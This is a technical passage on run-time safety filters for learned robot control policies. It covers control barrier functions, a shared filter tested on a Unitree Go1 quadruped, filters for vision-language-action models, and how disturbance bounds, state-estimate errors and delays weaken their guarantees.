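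Removing the filter removes the guarantee, however well the policy has learned. The filter checks every action the policy proposes, even in states that nobody tested, and the policy network has no such check of its own. A policy could complete 1,000 test runs without a failure and still have a failure rate of about 0.3%, which would mean three failures a day for a fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day. In the navigation test, switching off the filter raised the dual policy's failures from 10 to 73 per 1,000.

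*CBF-RL* gives two reasons for accepting this loss. Humanoids have limited computing power and little time for each decision, and their noisy state estimates make an explicit filter unreliable. The first reason is weak for this filter, which takes only a few arithmetic operations, but stronger for predictive filters and for barrier programs with many constraints.

The second reason depends on the task. On the stairs, the robot has no measurement of the next riser, so a run-time filter would lack the input it needs. In the obstacle task, the camera supplies the positions that a filter needs. Errors in those positions would weaken the filter's guarantee, but the policy has no guarantee without a filter. Unless the filter makes the robot unstable, the results support training with both parts and leaving the filter on.

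### One filter over many policies

The same filter can work with many policies if they control the same machine and must avoid the same failures. Its guarantee then still holds when the policy is replaced, although performance may change, as TWIST2 and SONIC showed.

Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024) tested this on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, in *One Filter to Deploy Them All*. Their filter uses a neural network to estimate the safety value function from a laser scan, the robot's state and a bound on disturbances. The filter corrects the commanded forward speed and turning rate, and a separate walking controller carries out the commands. They used the same network for every combination in the table, without retraining it. Each entry is the number of collisions in ten runs, without and then with the filter.

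| Controller | Normal floor | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| One learned policy for steering and walking | 1 → 0 | 9 → 1 |
| Planner that avoids obstacles, learned walking | 5 → 1 | 9 → 2 |
| Planner that ignores obstacles, learned walking | 10 → 0 | 10 → 2 |
| Planner that avoids obstacles, model-based walking | 5 → 0 | 10 → 1 |
| Planner that ignores obstacles, model-based walking | 10 → 0 | 10 → 3 |

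With the filter, collisions fell from 31 to 1 in 50 runs on the normal floor and from 48 to 9 on the slippery one. Three filtered runs avoided collisions but ran out of time. The filter also kept a person from steering the robot into a pillar, despite repeated attempts.

Researchers have since tried shared filters with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements and usually learn by imitating demonstrations. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) applied a filter with an exact simulator to several of these models. The filter raised the share of safe episodes in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. These tests were in simulation, and safety was still far from complete. In one combination, the share of safe episodes rose from 40.4% to 63.4%, but the filter also made seven previously safe episodes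 unsafe.

Such general-purpose robots also make it harder to keep the failure conditions fixed. Touching a cup is a failure if the task is to pick up the plate beside it, but necessary if the task is to pick up the cup. The barrier filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the policy's internal attention to identify the target and leaves that object out of its list of obstacles. If it identifies the wrong object, the constraints could be wrong even if the filter enforces them perfectly. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) lets users state the constraints in words, because constraints may differ between people and places even for the same task.

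A single level of strictness may not suit every policy. In preliminary tests with small racing cars, *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) made the filter stricter when the policy was less confident. The car's lap times matched those with the most permissive fixed filter in familiar conditions, and it was as safe as with the strictest fixed filter in unfamiliar ones.

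### What breaks a shared filter

A new policy can change the dynamics even if the robot's body stays the same. The Go1's filter sends speed commands to the walking controller, so the dynamics it has to account for include that controller. The robot may turn promptly under one controller and drift under another. Lin and colleagues treat the difference between the commanded and actual motion as a disturbance and estimate a bound on it from the robot's recent movements.

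Their simulations show that the filter depends heavily on this bound. With a planner that ignores obstacles, the robot collided in 80 of 100 runs without a filter, 8 with the complete filter, and 79 with a filter that lacked the disturbance estimate. With the learned policy that handles both steering and walking, the filter without the estimate did worse than no filter, with 35 collisions compared with 25.

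The estimate also lags behind changes in conditions, so a robot that steps onto an oily floor may slide into an obstacle before its recent movements reveal the change. If the bound is too large, the robot may stall in a narrow space. For tests in tight corridors, Lin and colleagues had to remove a safety margin of 0.49 metres that compensated for the network's errors.

Simplified models limit a guarantee in a similar way. In *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction*, Paredes and Hereid (2026) use an inverted-pendulum model to filter the foot placement of a simulated humanoid. Their proof covers only the pendulum, so the whole robot's safety depends on how closely it follows that model, which they could test but not prove.

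A filter with a perfect model can still fail if its state estimates are wrong. Suppose the car from the earlier examples is driving at 20 m/s, and its sensor overestimates the distance to the wall by 2 metres. A least-restrictive filter then starts full braking with 23 metres left instead of 25, and the car hits the wall at about 5.7 m/s. If engineers know that the error never exceeds 2 metres, they can subtract 2 metres from every measured distance.

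Missed deadlines have the same effect. If the filter takes half a second too long, the car travels another 10 metres before it brakes, and needs 35 metres to stop instead of 25. In *State-Action Control Barrier Functions*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) address one cause of such delays. A barrier function represented by a neural network often makes the correction a hard optimisation problem, so they learn a function of state and action whose form keeps the problem easy to solve. Their method can be applied to any trained policy, and tightening the constraints preserves the guarantee if the learning error is small enough.
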